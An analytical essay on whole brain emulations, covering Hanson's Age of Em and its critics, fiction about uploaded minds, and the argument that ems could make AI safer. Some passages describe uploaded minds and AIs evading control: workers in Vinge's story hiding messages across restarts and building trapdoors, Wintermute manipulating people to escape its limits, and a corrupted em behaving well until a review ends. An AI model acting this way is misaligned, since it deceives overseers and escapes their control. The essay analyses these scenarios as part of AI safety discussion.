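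Hanson reports that psychologists associate docility with a passive temperament. Passive people tend to be agreeable, which helps in most jobs, but they also tend to be neurotic, which doesn't help. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson adds that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850 and were still recognisably human, so ems who were somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today would be too.

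This is a good reply to the claim that ems would have almost no personality, but it doesn't show that they would stand up for themselves. A person can show great initiative at work and still accept any treatment from an employer, as some soldiers and carers do. Even if only one person in a million combined outstanding ability with complete indifference to their own interests, employers would have 7,000 candidates.

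Whether ems would be free thus depends less on their productivity than on the law, and therefore on how much sympathy people have for them. Caplan (2016) expects people to treat ems rather like video-game characters, and mentions episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people's feelings toward someone change once he turns out to be a machine. A reader replied with a story about a man overcome by guilt after hurting a cleaning robot that was built to shriek. These stories are weak evidence of how voters would respond to millions of articulate ems asking for rights.

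### Whether selection would stop at human minds

Alexander accepts most of Hanson's economics, but he doubts that competition would stop at favoring hard-working people. Hanson allows that firms could make small edits to minds, and suggests that many productive ems might accept an edit that suppressed sexual desire. Alexander says that enough of the antidepressant Paxil can already do this, and he thinks employers would go much further.

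Stimulants such as Adderall help people concentrate, but they can be addictive and damage the body. An em has no body to damage, and an employer could apply the drug's effect to selected parts of its brain and reload an earlier file if anything went wrong. Alexander fears that ems would become unable to let their minds wander at work. Worse, an employer might control the reward centres of an em's brain and make it feel delight only when doing its assigned task. Such an em would never want to rebel or even take a break. Alexander considers this worse than slavery, because a slave can at least wish to be free.

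He sees such ems as a step towards what he calls the "Ascended Economy", an idea he takes from reading the philosopher Nick Land. He imagines a company, run by algorithms, that makes batteries for trucks. Banks lend it money only to increase their own value. The trucks carry raw materials to other companies of the same kind, and the economy grows without benefiting any human.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Workers who take breaks get more done, and people whose minds wander notice hidden problems and opportunities. People who focus only on their task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex help hold relationships together. Hanson's example is Alexander, who has a demanding job as a psychiatrist and also writes long, careful essays. In an em economy, there would be demand for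 many copies of him, pretty much as he is. Hanson expects competition to adapt human traits to new purposes instead of discarding them.

Hanson cites research that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores about 1% a minute, which implies resting for roughly a tenth of the working day. These figures describe people with ordinary brains, so they show that an unedited em would need breaks, but they don't show whether editing could remove that need.

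Office politics is an even weaker example, because it often helps one worker at the expense of another. An employee who charms the boss may win a promotion without making the firm more productive. A firm choosing which em to copy a million times has good reason to prefer one that doesn't waste time on office politics.

A reader of Hanson's reply described why people would keep looking for profitable edits to ems. If researchers found a way to make an em do the same work with 10% less computing, its copies could take over an industry. By charging the copies half of what they saved, the researchers would collect about 5% of the industry's wages. Hanson is probably right about the early years, when nobody would know which parts of a mind were safe to change. But each successful edit would give people more reason to look for others, and he offers no assurance about the long run.

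### Economics and guesswork

Hanson traces the fears of Alexander and Caplan to a shared belief that competition leads to something hellish unless moral feelings or a shortage of workers holds it back. Economics predicts that firms will copy the minds that are most productive for their cost, but it doesn't predict what those minds will be like, so it can't settle on its own whether Alexander and Caplan are right.

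| Claim | Rests mainly on | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall to the cost of running an em | Supply and demand | Legal limits on copying, or a minimum wage |
| A few people supply most ems | Competition between employers | Jobs that reward variety, or few good volunteers |
| The economy doubles monthly | Growth theory, applied far outside its usual range | Anything essential that can't grow as fast |
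| Poor ems adopt farmers' values | Psychology, from comparisons of human societies | Hunger and danger, not low wages, shaping those values |
| Superorganisms outcompete other ems | Economics for the effect of an advantage, psychology for its size | Skills that copies lose when they end |
| The best workers are docile | Psychology | Complex work that needs independence |
| The best workers keep their human traits | Psychology, from people with unedited brains | Edits that preserve skill and remove the rest |

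Caplan (2016) writes that Hanson's whole analysis depends on which people firms would emulate, and that no standard academic theory covers that. Hanson claims only that his analysis would be useful in at least 30% of the futures that meet his assumptions.

How ems would behave depends heavily on who is emulated, as Caplan's review of five pages shows. He judged about 80% of the predictions on those pages to be wrong. Hanson counted 63% from the same comments and attributed half of those to Caplan's assumption that ems would be like robots.

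## What fiction has imagined

Hanson and his critics argue about the typical em, but a novelist has to turn one particular person into software and work out what happens next, which can expose problems that a general argument misses. Early stories preserved the brain itself. In a 1931 magazine story, aliens find a professor frozen in orbit after 40 million years, thaw his brain and put it in a metal body. Pohl and Moravec (1993) point out in *Souls in Silicon* that computers later offered a more hopeful place to keep a mind. Once characters were software, they could run at any speed, restart from a file or change their own desires. The danger in these stories may come from the em, from its owners or from rivalry between them.

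### Too fast or too slow for company

Frederik Pohl's Heechee novels are about Robinette Broadhead, a tycoon in a future where people use machines left by vanished aliens. He dies in *Heechee Rendezvous* (1984) but, as EBSCO's *Heechee Series* recounts, survives as a stored machine intelligence. In the later books he thinks so fast that he finds living people unbearably slow.

Pohl explored the same idea with the roboticist Hans Moravec in *Souls in Silicon*, part story and part popular science. The hero, addressed as "you", is nearly 90 and dying. Surgeons expose the bundle of fibres between the halves of your brain, and computer experts slide a fine comb of electrical contacts into it. A computer connected to the comb learns how your mind works and takes over as your brain fails. After that you can do in seconds what takes your living friends hours. You go back to the office and find your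 colleagues "just a little slow and dull".

This is a large understatement, because even at 1,000 times human speed, you would wait almost 17 hours for your boss to finish a one-minute remark. You later leave the company to explore Pluto for NASA. The New Horizons probe took nine and a half years to get there, which would feel like 9,500 years at that speed. You could slow down for meetings and pause during the flight, but Pohl and Moravec don't mention this. They spare you the worst of the loneliness by giving you stored friends who think as fast as you do.

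In *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994), Paul Durham wakes in June 2045 as a Copy, the novel's word for an em, and runs 17 times slower than the man he was copied from. An eight-hour working day outside lasts 28 minutes for him. If he had a robot body in the real world, he would see other people as a blur.

In *Permutation City*, Copies are slow because computing is expensive. According to Fantasy Literature's review, the long fall in the price of computing has ended, and Copies who can't pay are switched off until computing power becomes available. The richest have private computers and trust funds. Others buy computing power on a world market and slow down when the price rises. The poorest run too slowly for most jobs, so they can't earn the money to run faster.

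Egan's world and Hanson's differ mainly in the price of emulation. If an hour of emulation at human speed costs less than a worker's hourly wage, employers will run ems and wages will fall, as Hanson describes. If it costs far more, as in Egan's world, emulation is a luxury for people who are already rich, and an em without savings can't earn enough to pay for its own running. Each world is consistent with its assumed price. In both, a large difference in speed cuts ems off from the people they knew, whether the ems run faster or slower.

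### A mind that someone else can restart

Pohl's stored minds also remember more than living people. The hero of *Souls in Silicon* can recite the batting average of every Mets catcher since 1960, because the figures are in an attached data file. Other writers saw that whoever controls an em's files can decide what it forgets.

In Egan's novel, Durham is the fifth Copy of himself. The first four each ended their own lives within 15 minutes of waking, as they experienced it. 98% of Copies come from people who are very old or terminally ill, and 15% of those decide that they can't bear to continue. Every Copy of a young, healthy person has quit so far. Durham finds the emergency exit, which looks like a parachute, and pulls the lever, but it comes off in his hand. He finds a note in the pack from the original Durham, who has disabled the exit because he couldn't afford another scan. The original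 had already restarted the earlier Copies hundreds of times, changing their surroundings in the hope that one would want to stay.

This is a serious problem for the idea that an em can agree to a copy's fate in advance. Nobody deceived Durham, and he had prepared for a long time. But he had comforted himself with the thought that he would also be the man outside, and when he woke as the Copy, that comfort was gone. The original became ruthless once the Copy's future was no longer his own. Shulman's em, about to split, cared equally about both its successors, but Durham's case shows how someone might sincerely expect to feel that way and be wrong. An employer could look for a volunteer who minded less, whereas Durham was experimenting on himself and had no one else to try.

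In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), a hacker called Case needs help from his dead teacher, McCoy Pauley, known as the Dixie Flatline, so Case's team steals a recording of Pauley's mind. The recording has Pauley's skills, jokes and reflexes, but it cannot form lasting memories on its own. When Case disconnects it and plugs it in again, it has forgotten their last conversation, so he links it to a separate memory bank. It resembles an emulation whose builders copied how neurons fire but not how the connections between them change. The Flatline does what Case asks, and in return wants only for Case to "erase this goddamn thing" when the job is over.

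Vernor Vinge's "The Cookie Monster" (2003) is about emulated workers who don't know they are being restarted. Dixie Mae Leigh has just begun a customer support job at a technology company when she gets an insulting email that mentions a fire she started as a child, which almost nobody knows about. She goes looking for the sender and, in another building, meets graduate students marking exams who think the date is a week earlier than she does. In a third building, intelligence analysts think it is August, and one of the students, Ellen, meets a copy of herself.

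The workers are all uploads. A professor named Gerry Reich scanned them when they came to take a job test, and he now runs them far faster than real time. The customer support staff answer questions for one day, while they are most enthusiastic, and then Reich restarts them. The exam markers also get one day, while the analysts get three months to study a single hour of internet traffic. Reich isolates the groups with longer jobs more strictly, because they have more time to notice that something is wrong. Shulman's method of restarting a worker from its best moment appears here seven years before his paper, described by the workers who are being restarted.

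Vinge also found a weakness in the method. Reich has another upload, a graduate student called Rob Lusk, who designs better computers for him in year-long runs. Each new Lusk has to build on the last one's results, so Reich gives him the files and pretends that other researchers produced them. Lusk and a colleague learn to hide messages to their successors in those files. When Dixie Mae reaches them, they open one and discover that this is their 1,237th run. At 1,000 times human speed, the earlier runs would have taken about 15 months in the outside world.

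An employer who wants only fresh, cheerful answers to customers can erase everything between runs, but one who wants research to progress has to carry something forward, and the workers may be able to use it to communicate. The escape plan in the story also depends on Reich being unable to read his workers' thoughts directly. Hanson likewise doubts that anyone will understand in detail how a brain works, but Shulman assumes that a superorganism could inspect its members' software for signs of disloyalty. If so, Lusk would probably have failed.

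Reich has a spy among the workers, a journalism student named Victor, who believes that his memories will return to his own body when the job is over. The two Ellens tell him that merging the memories back is impossible and that Reich must have faked the demonstration he saw. An em that couldn't check such a promise might cooperate for years and get nothing in return.

The owner is harder to identify in qntm's "Lena" (2021), a story in the form of an encyclopedia entry on MMAcevedo, a scan of the neurology graduate Miguel Acevedo. Muffett's *As a friend described it* reproduces the story's opening, which dates the scan to 1 August 2031 and calls it the first that could run without quickly crashing. The story's title recalls a photograph of a *Playboy* model that engineers used for decades as a standard test image without her consent.

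Acevedo volunteers for the scan and at first guards the file. Courts later decide that he has no right to control its use, and it spreads widely. Most other scans in the story wake in terror, but his wakes cheerful and eager to help, which makes it easy to put to work. Near the end of his life, people can run millions of copies at 100 times human speed. A million copies at that speed would together live through 100 million years in each calendar year. Acevedo calls the upload the greatest mistake of his life and wishes he could delete every copy.

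*A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* (Mercator, 2023) says that qntm meant to explore dehumanisation and automation. The story conveys much of this through its flat tone. The entry lists the scan's file size and suitable tasks as a technical manual would, and no single character is cruel to Acevedo. Hanson expects employers to copy the best workers they can find, but people in the story copy Acevedo partly because his scan came first and is easy to use. That is a plausible alternative, since old standards often survive because everyone already has them.

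### Edited desires and old grudges

An em's owner could change its wants as well as its memories, and in *Permutation City* some Copies do this to themselves. One of them, Peer, has a program that gives him a new passion at random intervals. He writes comic operas, then loves mathematics, then becomes a carpenter who makes well over 100,000 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying. Each passion feels entirely his own while it lasts. In a reader review of the novel, BigEnk (2025) asks how much people can change themselves before they become someone else.

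Peer's program is close to what Alexander fears employers would use, an edit that makes an em delight only in its assigned task. Peer chose his program and an employee might not have, but the experience could be identical for both, so an owner would prove very little by pointing to a contented em. The novel also assumes that a program can install a love of carpentry without disturbing the rest of a mind. Hanson thinks ems will allow only limited tweaks, and if he is right, Peer is a much less likely figure than Durham.

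In Vinge's story, Lusk and his colleague are prisoners who need someone in another building to find them. Dixie Mae can't stand being insulted, so over many runs they refine the email until it reliably makes her angry enough to walk out of her job and search the whole site. At the end of the day she writes the next insult herself. Shulman imagines an employer that tests copies until it knows exactly how they will behave. The prisoners do the same to Dixie Mae, with her help, and use what they learn against the employer.

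The animated series *Pantheon* (2022), based on stories by Ken Liu, shows how uploaded people might act on ordinary human attachments. Maddie, a bullied teenager, starts receiving messages from her father, who had supposedly died. A technology company had destroyed his brain by scanning it, then set the upload to work. The company wants only his skill as a programmer, but it can't copy that without also copying his love for his family. He breaks the company's restrictions to protect his daughter.

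An engineer named Chanda works for a company that uploads him against his will and keeps him working in a virtual office that he takes for the real one. When he discovers the truth, he goes after the man responsible. Governments soon realise that a person who can move through computer networks at great speed can be used as a weapon, and they all want one.

Maddie's father and Chanda are both faithful copies, and the danger comes from the motives they already had as humans, not from strange new goals. A father's loyalty to his daughter may be admirable, but it gives him no particular reason to protect other people's children. An employee who would have sued his boss as a human can do far more damage as an upload. The series is also the only one of these works in which competition between states is central to what happens to the uploads.

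### Exploitation and takeover

| Work | Danger from the em | Danger from its owners | Danger from rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pohl's later Heechee novels | Little, apart from impatience with the living | None, since Broadhead is rich and free | Little, since the main enemy is alien |
| *Permutation City* | Little | Durham's original removes his way out | Competition for computing power leaves poor Copies slow |
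| *Neuromancer* | Little, since the Flatline does as he is told | They use him as a tool | A struggle between other powers, with him as equipment |
| "The Cookie Monster" | A planned revolt | Reich scans people without consent and restarts them | None, while Reich keeps his secret |
| "Lena" | None | A whole industry runs copies against Acevedo's wishes | Little, beyond ordinary demand for cheap labour |
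| *Pantheon* | Revenge, and loyalty to one's own side | Employers upload people and confine them | An arms race between states |

Owners do most of the harm in four of the six works. The characters they harm are usually alone, even when there are millions of them. Two commentaries on "Lena" connect it with Gibson. In the MetaFilter discussion *Person of the Year 2031* (2021), a reader responded to a passage from the story by quoting the Flatline's request to be erased, and *Vat Brains Dream of Deletion* (2023) compares the two characters at more length. Both have achieved a kind of immortality and want it to end.

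Futurists who worry about safety mostly write about dangers other than the mistreatment of ems, although Caplan and Alexander both discuss it at length. Shulman's argument leads to superorganisms and a police state that never ends, and Bostrom's to an economy in which complete minds may disappear. Safety writers generally start from humanity as a whole and ask who will end up in control. Storytellers need someone for the reader to follow, and one em in a locked room is easier to care about than two billion copies in a successful clan. They are therefore likely to write too little about dangers that come from large numbers of perfectly happy ems.

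Exploitation can also lead to an attempted takeover. Vinge tells his story from the workers' side, so their hidden messages look courageous. From Reich's side, the same events would be a failure to contain AI. The systems he uses to design his computers have passed secrets from one restart to the next, built trapdoors into the new machines and recruited other programs to help. By the end, Dixie Mae is looking forward to the day when they come for him, a plan she wouldn't have if he hadn't enslaved her.

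Gibson gives the takeover plot to Wintermute, an AI that isn't an em. Built by a wealthy family's company, Wintermute manipulates Case and his team into helping it break free of its legal and technical limits. The recorded human has no such ambitions. Some later arguments about safety make a similar distinction between familiar human minds and alien artificial ones, although Pohl's tycoon and Vinge's angry workers are stored humans who have ambitions too.

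### What a story can show

A story can test whether a set of assumptions is consistent, because its author has to say what happens next and readers can look for where it stops making sense. Readers have checked *Permutation City* thoroughly in this way. In the novel, Durham runs the moments of a Copy, an emulated mind, in the wrong order, and the Copy notices nothing. He concludes that a mind doesn't need a computer, since its moments could be scattered like dust across the universe and still form a continuous life.

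*Dust*, a critical note on the novel, objects to the part of the experiment in which the computer runs the Copy backwards, calculating its final state first, including its memories of the previous ten seconds. The critic doesn't believe that anyone could calculate those memories without first calculating the moments that produced them. If so, the computer has already run the Copy forwards, and the backward run adds nothing. Egan has a different objection to his own theory. If every arrangement of the dust that contained an observer were real, observers surrounded by chaos would vastly outnumber those in an orderly universe like this one. These problems don't affect the parts of the novel about slow Copies and locked exits, which rest on ordinary assumptions about cost and human nature.

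Stories can also reveal consequences that general arguments have overlooked. Durham's regret and Lusk's hidden files are good examples because neither depends on the details of the plot. Anyone who proposes to restart a research team every year has to explain how the team will use last year's results without also receiving last year's messages. Authors can overlook consequences too. Egan says he most regrets the novel's uncritical treatment of letting intelligent life evolve inside a simulated world, which would involve immense suffering.

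None of this shows that a story is likely to come true. Egan made up his figures of 15% and 100%. Details make a story more convincing but less probable, because each is one more thing that has to happen. "Lena" requires a working scanner, a file that spreads beyond its owner's control, courts that won't help him, and a scan that stays useful for decades. It also requires employers who find an uploaded person cheaper or better than other software. If these five conditions were independent and each had an even chance, all of them would be met about 3% of the time. The last is now harder to take for granted, because language models already do many office tasks without anyone's brain being copied. Mercator compares the way people use these models to the way they use brain scans in the story.

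The number of stories about mistreated ems isn't evidence either. Writers choose events that make good stories, and a novel about a well-treated em would be hard to sell. They also read one another. When Vinge's two Ellens begin to suspect that they are uploads, they list nine earlier works with similar plots, including one by Pohl and one by Moravec. Agreement among writers is therefore much less persuasive than it would be if they had reached the same conclusion separately.

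Pohl and Moravec use science fiction's record to argue that storing a mind in a machine is likely. They admit that the idea is science fiction, but reply that nuclear power, spaceships, television and robots once were too. A fair list would also include what science fiction has promised without success, such as time machines and travel faster than light. Their better argument comes from the trend in computing power, and they acknowledge gaps, such as parts of the brain that their comb would not reach. They guessed in 1993 that the operation might be available in 20 to 50 years, or between 2013 and 2043.

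## The argument that ems would be safer

The argument that ems could make the future safer starts from a fear of de novo AI. A mind much cleverer than people could rearrange the world to suit its goals, and most rearrangements on that scale would leave nobody alive. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon and Shulman compare designing a powerful AI that would spare humanity to threading a needle, and they suggest giving the task to ems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do roughly everything a human mind can.) Anna Salamon presented the idea in a talk, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI, published the transcript.

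The strongest version of the argument starts from the premise that someone will eventually build AI far more capable than any person, and that doing it safely will take a great deal of skill and time. Fast ems copied from excellent researchers would have more of both than biological people. It also holds that getting to ems first would be less dangerous than going straight to AI, because ems would begin with human values and people already know roughly what a human mind can do. Governments could write the rules for ems before any existed, and ems would pull ahead of humanity slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes.

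Defenders of this argument claim only that ems would be safer than the AI people would otherwise build. Salamon showed a picture of marching soldiers when she mentioned the downside of human values. Eth argues that if a highly competent team of ems couldn't build a safe AI, biological humans would be even less likely to manage it. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that finished ems would probably be worth the risk, given the danger AI already poses, and objects only to the research needed to make them. The possibility that an em might be cruel therefore doesn't refute the argument. A critic has to show that ems would be about as dangerous as the alternative, or that trying to make them would do too much harm.

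Salamon described four outcomes that would last once they arrived: human extinction, totalitarian rule, a controlled "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves, and an uncontrolled one. She thought neither today's world nor a world of ems would last, because people or ems would go on to build AI. The argument therefore depends on whether passing through a world of ems makes a good outcome more likely. She thought it probably would, but concluded only that speeding up emulation was worth investigating.

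### Human values, compared with what

A faithful em would inherit the scanned person's motives, while a de novo AI might share no motives with any human. Eth illustrates the difference with a J-shaped graph that plots how safe an AI is likely to be against how closely it resembles a human brain. Safety falls at first because borrowing more from the brain makes an AI messier and harder to align with any chosen values. It rises steeply at the end because an AI that is almost exactly like a brain has human values of its own. Neuromorphic AI is in the dip, and ems are at the top. The curve is based on Eth's judgement, not measurements.

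In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom agrees that ems would be more likely than other AIs to have human-like motives, rather than caring only about paperclips or the digits of pi. But he doubts that this would make them much safer, because people can be cruel, and even good character might not survive superhuman intelligence and a chance to rule the world.

The comparative reply is that ems would still be safer than some other AIs, because even a bad human usually wants some other people to exist. A dictator needs subjects and probably wants company, while an AI that only makes paperclips has no need for people. This is a reasonable argument that ems are less likely to cause human extinction, but it does little to show that they are less likely to impose totalitarian rule, since every totalitarian ruler so far has had human values.

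Mineault and colleagues note the long-standing argument for emulation that a detailed brain model would share human values, but they would rather copy particular strengths, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate, and leave out known weaknesses. On Eth's curve, such a partial copy could fall in the dip. But his graph measures only how much of the brain an AI resembles, not which parts, and a careful choice of parts might do better than the curve implies.

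The advantage of starting with human values also depends on how well developers can give values to a de novo AI. In 2017, Eth thought it would be difficult to specify fairness for a machine. That now looks less difficult, because language models have learned from human writing to discuss fairness quite sensibly. But Bostrom had already argued that an AI could know exactly what people meant and not care, so understanding would not be the main difficulty. That problem remains, and copying a person who does care is still one way around it. However, the 2026 post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls the safety case for ems weak. It argues that ems are not obviously more trustworthy than AI, and that researchers may learn little from them about human values that they couldn't learn more cheaply from people and language models.

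### Knowing what an em can do

Bostrom finds it plausible that people would understand an em's abilities better than those of an AI built from scratch, because they have long experience of human strengths and weaknesses. Mineault and colleagues add that a detailed brain model might fail in more human ways. An overworked em bookkeeper might become careless and try to hide the mistakes, and an experienced manager would know what to look for. An AI built from scratch might keep perfect books for a year and then fail in a way that no human bookkeeper has.

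Salamon would also test the same em repeatedly from a saved state, like the bank clerk left alone with unguarded money, and give it a carefully limited role. But even if none of 1,000 copies took the money, by a standard statistical rule the true rate of theft could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 thieves among a million copies. Developers can also test a de novo AI repeatedly by restarting it from a file, so this isn't a special advantage of ems, though people have a better idea of which temptations to try on an em.

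Bostrom's main objection is that people could know what an em can do now without knowing how it would respond to changes meant to make it smarter. Competent, safety-conscious programmers might design an AI that was easier to understand, both before and after modification. This objection was stronger when people expected to design AI by hand than it is now, when developers train systems they only partly understand.

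Someone could avoid the problem by changing only an em's speed and never its mind. Salamon warns that editing could quickly make a brain inhuman. But her plan still requires ems to do more than any human team has done, and nobody has seen how a person behaves after centuries of work alongside thousands of copies of themselves. The premise is fairly strong for an unmodified em doing a familiar job, but much weaker for the ems that would have to build a safe AI.

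### Preparing before they arrive

Salamon argues that because ems would be relatively familiar, people could build more of the safety infrastructure before the technology arrived. For example, lawmakers could decide now whether an em owns its saved file, or who may copy it. Many existing institutions would need adapting, but they were at least designed for human minds.

Governments might also have more warning before ems arrive. A new idea could bring powerful AI with little warning, but Bostrom notes that emulation requires many laborious steps, including fast scanning facilities, image-processing software and detailed models of neurons. In 2014 he was confident that ems were at least 15 to 20 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise finds that scanning resolution and simulation speed are clearer milestones than AI benchmarks.

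Those milestones leave out what may be the last step, discovering the rules by which synapses change over weeks. Scanning resolution can improve steadily for 20 years without showing how close researchers are to finding those rules. If they are found last, emulations might go from useless to employable quite suddenly. Warning also helps only if governments respond to it, and they may not want to put much effort into the rights of workers who don't exist yet.

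Bostrom outlines an institution that ems could prepare in advance to review their own enhancements. They first apply a new enhancement to a few ems, and a panel of unenhanced ems studies the effects. If the panel is satisfied, the other ems may have the enhancement too. If it finds that the first group's motives have changed for the worse, those ems get no further enhancements and lose their say in important decisions. This is a sensible safeguard, but the reviewers would have to judge minds cleverer than their own, and a corrupted em might deliberately behave well until the review was over.

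Ems' likeness to humans makes them easier to govern, but it also raises ethical objections to experimenting on them, which could weaken the safeguard as well. Regulation might slow research on how to test and adjust an em's motives, and Bostrom fears that somebody might then enhance ems to dangerous levels before anyone had finished that research. Strict rules in one country could also let less scrupulous teams elsewhere take the lead.

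### Whether the takeoff would be slower

The takeoff is the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to far above it. Eth expects the takeoff to be much slower with ems because the brain is messy and hard to improve. He also points out that the world already contains seven billion beings with human-level intelligence, and none of them has taken it over. If an em turned out to be dangerous, people would probably have time to stop it, but they might not if an AI was far more capable than the cleverest human when it first ran.

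Seven billion people, though, have different interests and all think at about the same speed. A million fast copies of one person would be a very different opponent. Salamon lists copying, higher speed and easier coordination among the reasons to expect AGI to change the world quickly, and ems would have all three advantages.

Bostrom says it isn't clear why emulation should lead to a slower takeoff, but he suggests two possible reasons. An AI might combine all the available computing power into one enormous mind, while ems would get ahead of people only by being faster and more numerous. Ems might also have less of a "hardware overhang", his term for a stock of computers much larger than the first machine minds need. Suppose 10^21 operations per second are available worldwide. That is enough for a million AIs if each needs 10^15 to run at human speed, but for only 1,000 ems if each needs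 10^18, as Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for a network of spiking neurons.

Grace, in the reading guide *Superintelligence 27*, thinks it unclear that the change would be slower with ems, and sees an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. An almost complete emulation might be worthless, while a complete one could do almost any job. By contrast, an AI half as good as a human translator can still earn money, which gives society time to adjust.

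The size of the overhang depends on which technology comes last. If computing power is the last obstacle, the first em will be slow and expensive, and the takeoff may be gradual. If brain science is the last obstacle, fast computers will already exist, and the owners of the first working em could copy it thousands of times on its first day. Salamon thinks computational neuroscience is the most likely bottleneck. If she is right, the overhang could be large and the takeoff fast.

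Bostrom also questions whether a slower takeoff would be better. It would give people more time to keep control, but it would also make competition among many powerful groups more likely afterwards, and he strongly doubts that this would be good.

### Four thousand years in four

The most striking part of Salamon's talk is about time. The United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leading project in a race to build ems had the same lead and could run its ems 1,000 times faster than humans, it would have

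4 × 1,000 = 4,000 experienced years

to design careful safety measures before its rivals caught up. That is longer than the time since Hammurabi wrote his laws. Bostrom's version has a lead of only six months but ems that run 100,000 times faster than people, which gives them 50,000 years. He assumes that these first ems would be cooperative, patient and concerned with safety, and adds that they could send out many copies to work on separate parts of the problem.

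The example requires a great deal of computing power. At an illustrative price of $10 per hour of emulation at human speed, running one em for four years at 1,000 times that speed would cost about $350 million, and a team of 100 would cost $35 billion. A government could afford this if enough fast computers existed. But having that many would create a hardware overhang, which would make a rapid takeoff more likely. People who argue that ems would be safer therefore can't easily assume that hardware will be plentiful enough for this research if they also rely on its scarcity to slow the takeoff.

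Experiments would still run on clock time. Suppose the ems need to train an AI for three months to see whether a safety method works. In four years they can do this only 16 times in a row, and they wait 250 experienced years for each result. With enough machines they could run several experiments at once, but they couldn't use the result of one to design another that was already running.

Fast ems would also find computers slow. Salamon counts this as an advantage, because any AI they experimented on would seem slower too. If the ems ran 1,000 times faster than humans, an AI that thought 100 times faster than a human would have only a tenth of their speed, so they could follow what it was doing and stop it.

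She connects this with a joke by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Ems would speed up as computers improve, so the tools for destroying the world would not seem to them to get any faster. This is an advantage over biological researchers, but computers that seem slow to ems would make AI harder to study as well as easier to watch.

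The argument's biggest omission is what rivals might do. If a company were one year away from a powerful de novo AI, a four-year lead in emulation would give the ems only 1,000 experienced years instead of 4,000. Theft could end the lead even sooner, as it helped to end the American lead in nuclear weapons. A spy who copied an em's file would get a working copy of the researcher along with the research. If the theft happened a week after the first em started, the lead would have lasted about 19 experienced years.

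Once several projects had ems, they might race to build AI. Bostrom describes a model in which each team's progress depends on its ability and on how little it spends on safety. If the teams are equally able, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so they all spend nothing on safety. The danger is greater when there are more teams and when differences in ability matter less. Ems could make the race more dangerous by making the teams more equal in ability, especially if rivals were running copies of the same engineer.

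Bostrom mentions that the leading project could use its six months to form a singleton and so prevent competition. Its ems could then take as long as they liked over AI safety. This would be the surest way to make the later AI safer, but the project would first have to take control of the world, which is one of the things people fear ems might do.

### The second transition

Ems would probably not be the last kind of machine intelligence. Salamon reasons that if human researchers can design an AI that outperforms people, simulated human researchers can do it faster. Bostrom expects mature AI to be more powerful than any em because its designers don't have to keep the structure of a human brain. Mature AI would make ems obsolete, except as a way of preserving particular people, but ems could not make mature AI obsolete.

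He calls the move from a world of ems to one with more powerful AI a second transition. There may be two dangerous transitions to get through if ems come first, but only one if AI does. Eth agrees that the transition to AI would probably be much the riskier, so he thinks ems would affect safety mainly by changing how that transition goes.

There are several reasons to think ems would make the development of AI safer. Fast and numerous ems would be less outmatched by a new AI than biological people would, although Bostrom gives this limited weight because the gap could still be wide. Eth borrows Hanson's prediction that typical ems would be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today. Hanson also gives at least weak reasons to expect them to be more law-abiding and better prepared for disasters. But Eth concedes that firms in a highly competitive em economy might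 decide that safeguards were too expensive.

Ems could also help teach an AI human values. Some researchers propose letting an AI learn what people want by observing them and receiving their feedback. Biological humans can give only a limited amount of feedback, but 1,000 ems running at 1,000 times human speed could give a million hours of it every hour. Eth also discusses a proposal to connect an AI to a human nervous system so that the AI carries out what the human wants. Connecting it to a software brain would surely be easier, and a fast em might keep up with the AI, whereas a biological human would slow it down.

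People might have less need for AI in a world that already had ems, because ems could do most of the same work. They would also have reason to police computers closely, since criminals could use them to run stolen ems. But an em economy that doubled every month could spend far more on AI research, even if the research received a smaller share of income.

Bostrom concludes that having ems first would probably reduce the danger from AI, but that the total danger is very unclear once the risk from ems is included. A little algebra shows why. Let e be the probability that ems lead to a catastrophe, a′ the probability that AI built after ems does so if the world has survived that long, and a the probability of catastrophe from AI built without ems. The world survives both transitions with probability (1 − e)(1 − a′), so getting ems first is better only if

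1 − (1 − e)(1 − a′) < a

Suppose, purely for illustration, that e = 0.2, a′ = 0.3 and a = 0.5. The total risk with ems first is then

1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44

This is less than 0.5, so developing ems first is slightly better. If the risk from ems is 0.3 instead of 0.2, the total becomes 0.51 and going straight to AI is better. Going straight to AI is also better if ems reduce the risk from AI slightly less than expected, because the total is 0.52 when a′ is 0.4 instead of 0.3. Nobody can estimate any of these probabilities to within 0.1.

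Rearranging the inequality gives the largest risk from ems that would still leave ems first as the better choice:

e < (a − a′) / (1 − a′)

The table assumes that having ems first always reduces the risk from AI by 40%, as in the example. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Risk from AI without ems | Risk from AI after ems | Ems first is better if the risk from ems is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | About 4% |
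| 50% | 30% | About 29% |
| 90% | 54% | About 78% |

The more dangerous AI would otherwise be, the more risk from ems is worth accepting. Someone who thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving AI without help should want ems to come first only if ems are very safe, but someone who expects AI to kill everyone has little to lose by trying ems first. Bostrom similarly says that developing ems first should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about biological humans managing the change to AI.

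People who use the inequality also have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe. If only extinction counts, e may be fairly low, because human-like minds would probably want some people to survive. If a permanent dictatorship also counts, as it should given Salamon's list of outcomes, e could be much higher.

### If ems are not coming first

Bostrom thinks promoting emulation makes most sense for someone who expects ems and AI to arrive at about the same time without intervention, because a modest push could then change which comes first. It is now hard to believe that they would arrive so close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes to Sandberg and Bostrom an estimate of about a 50% chance of ems by 2064. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which reports expert forecasts, concludes that ems, if they ever arrive, will probably come in the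 distant future, after AGI, or both.

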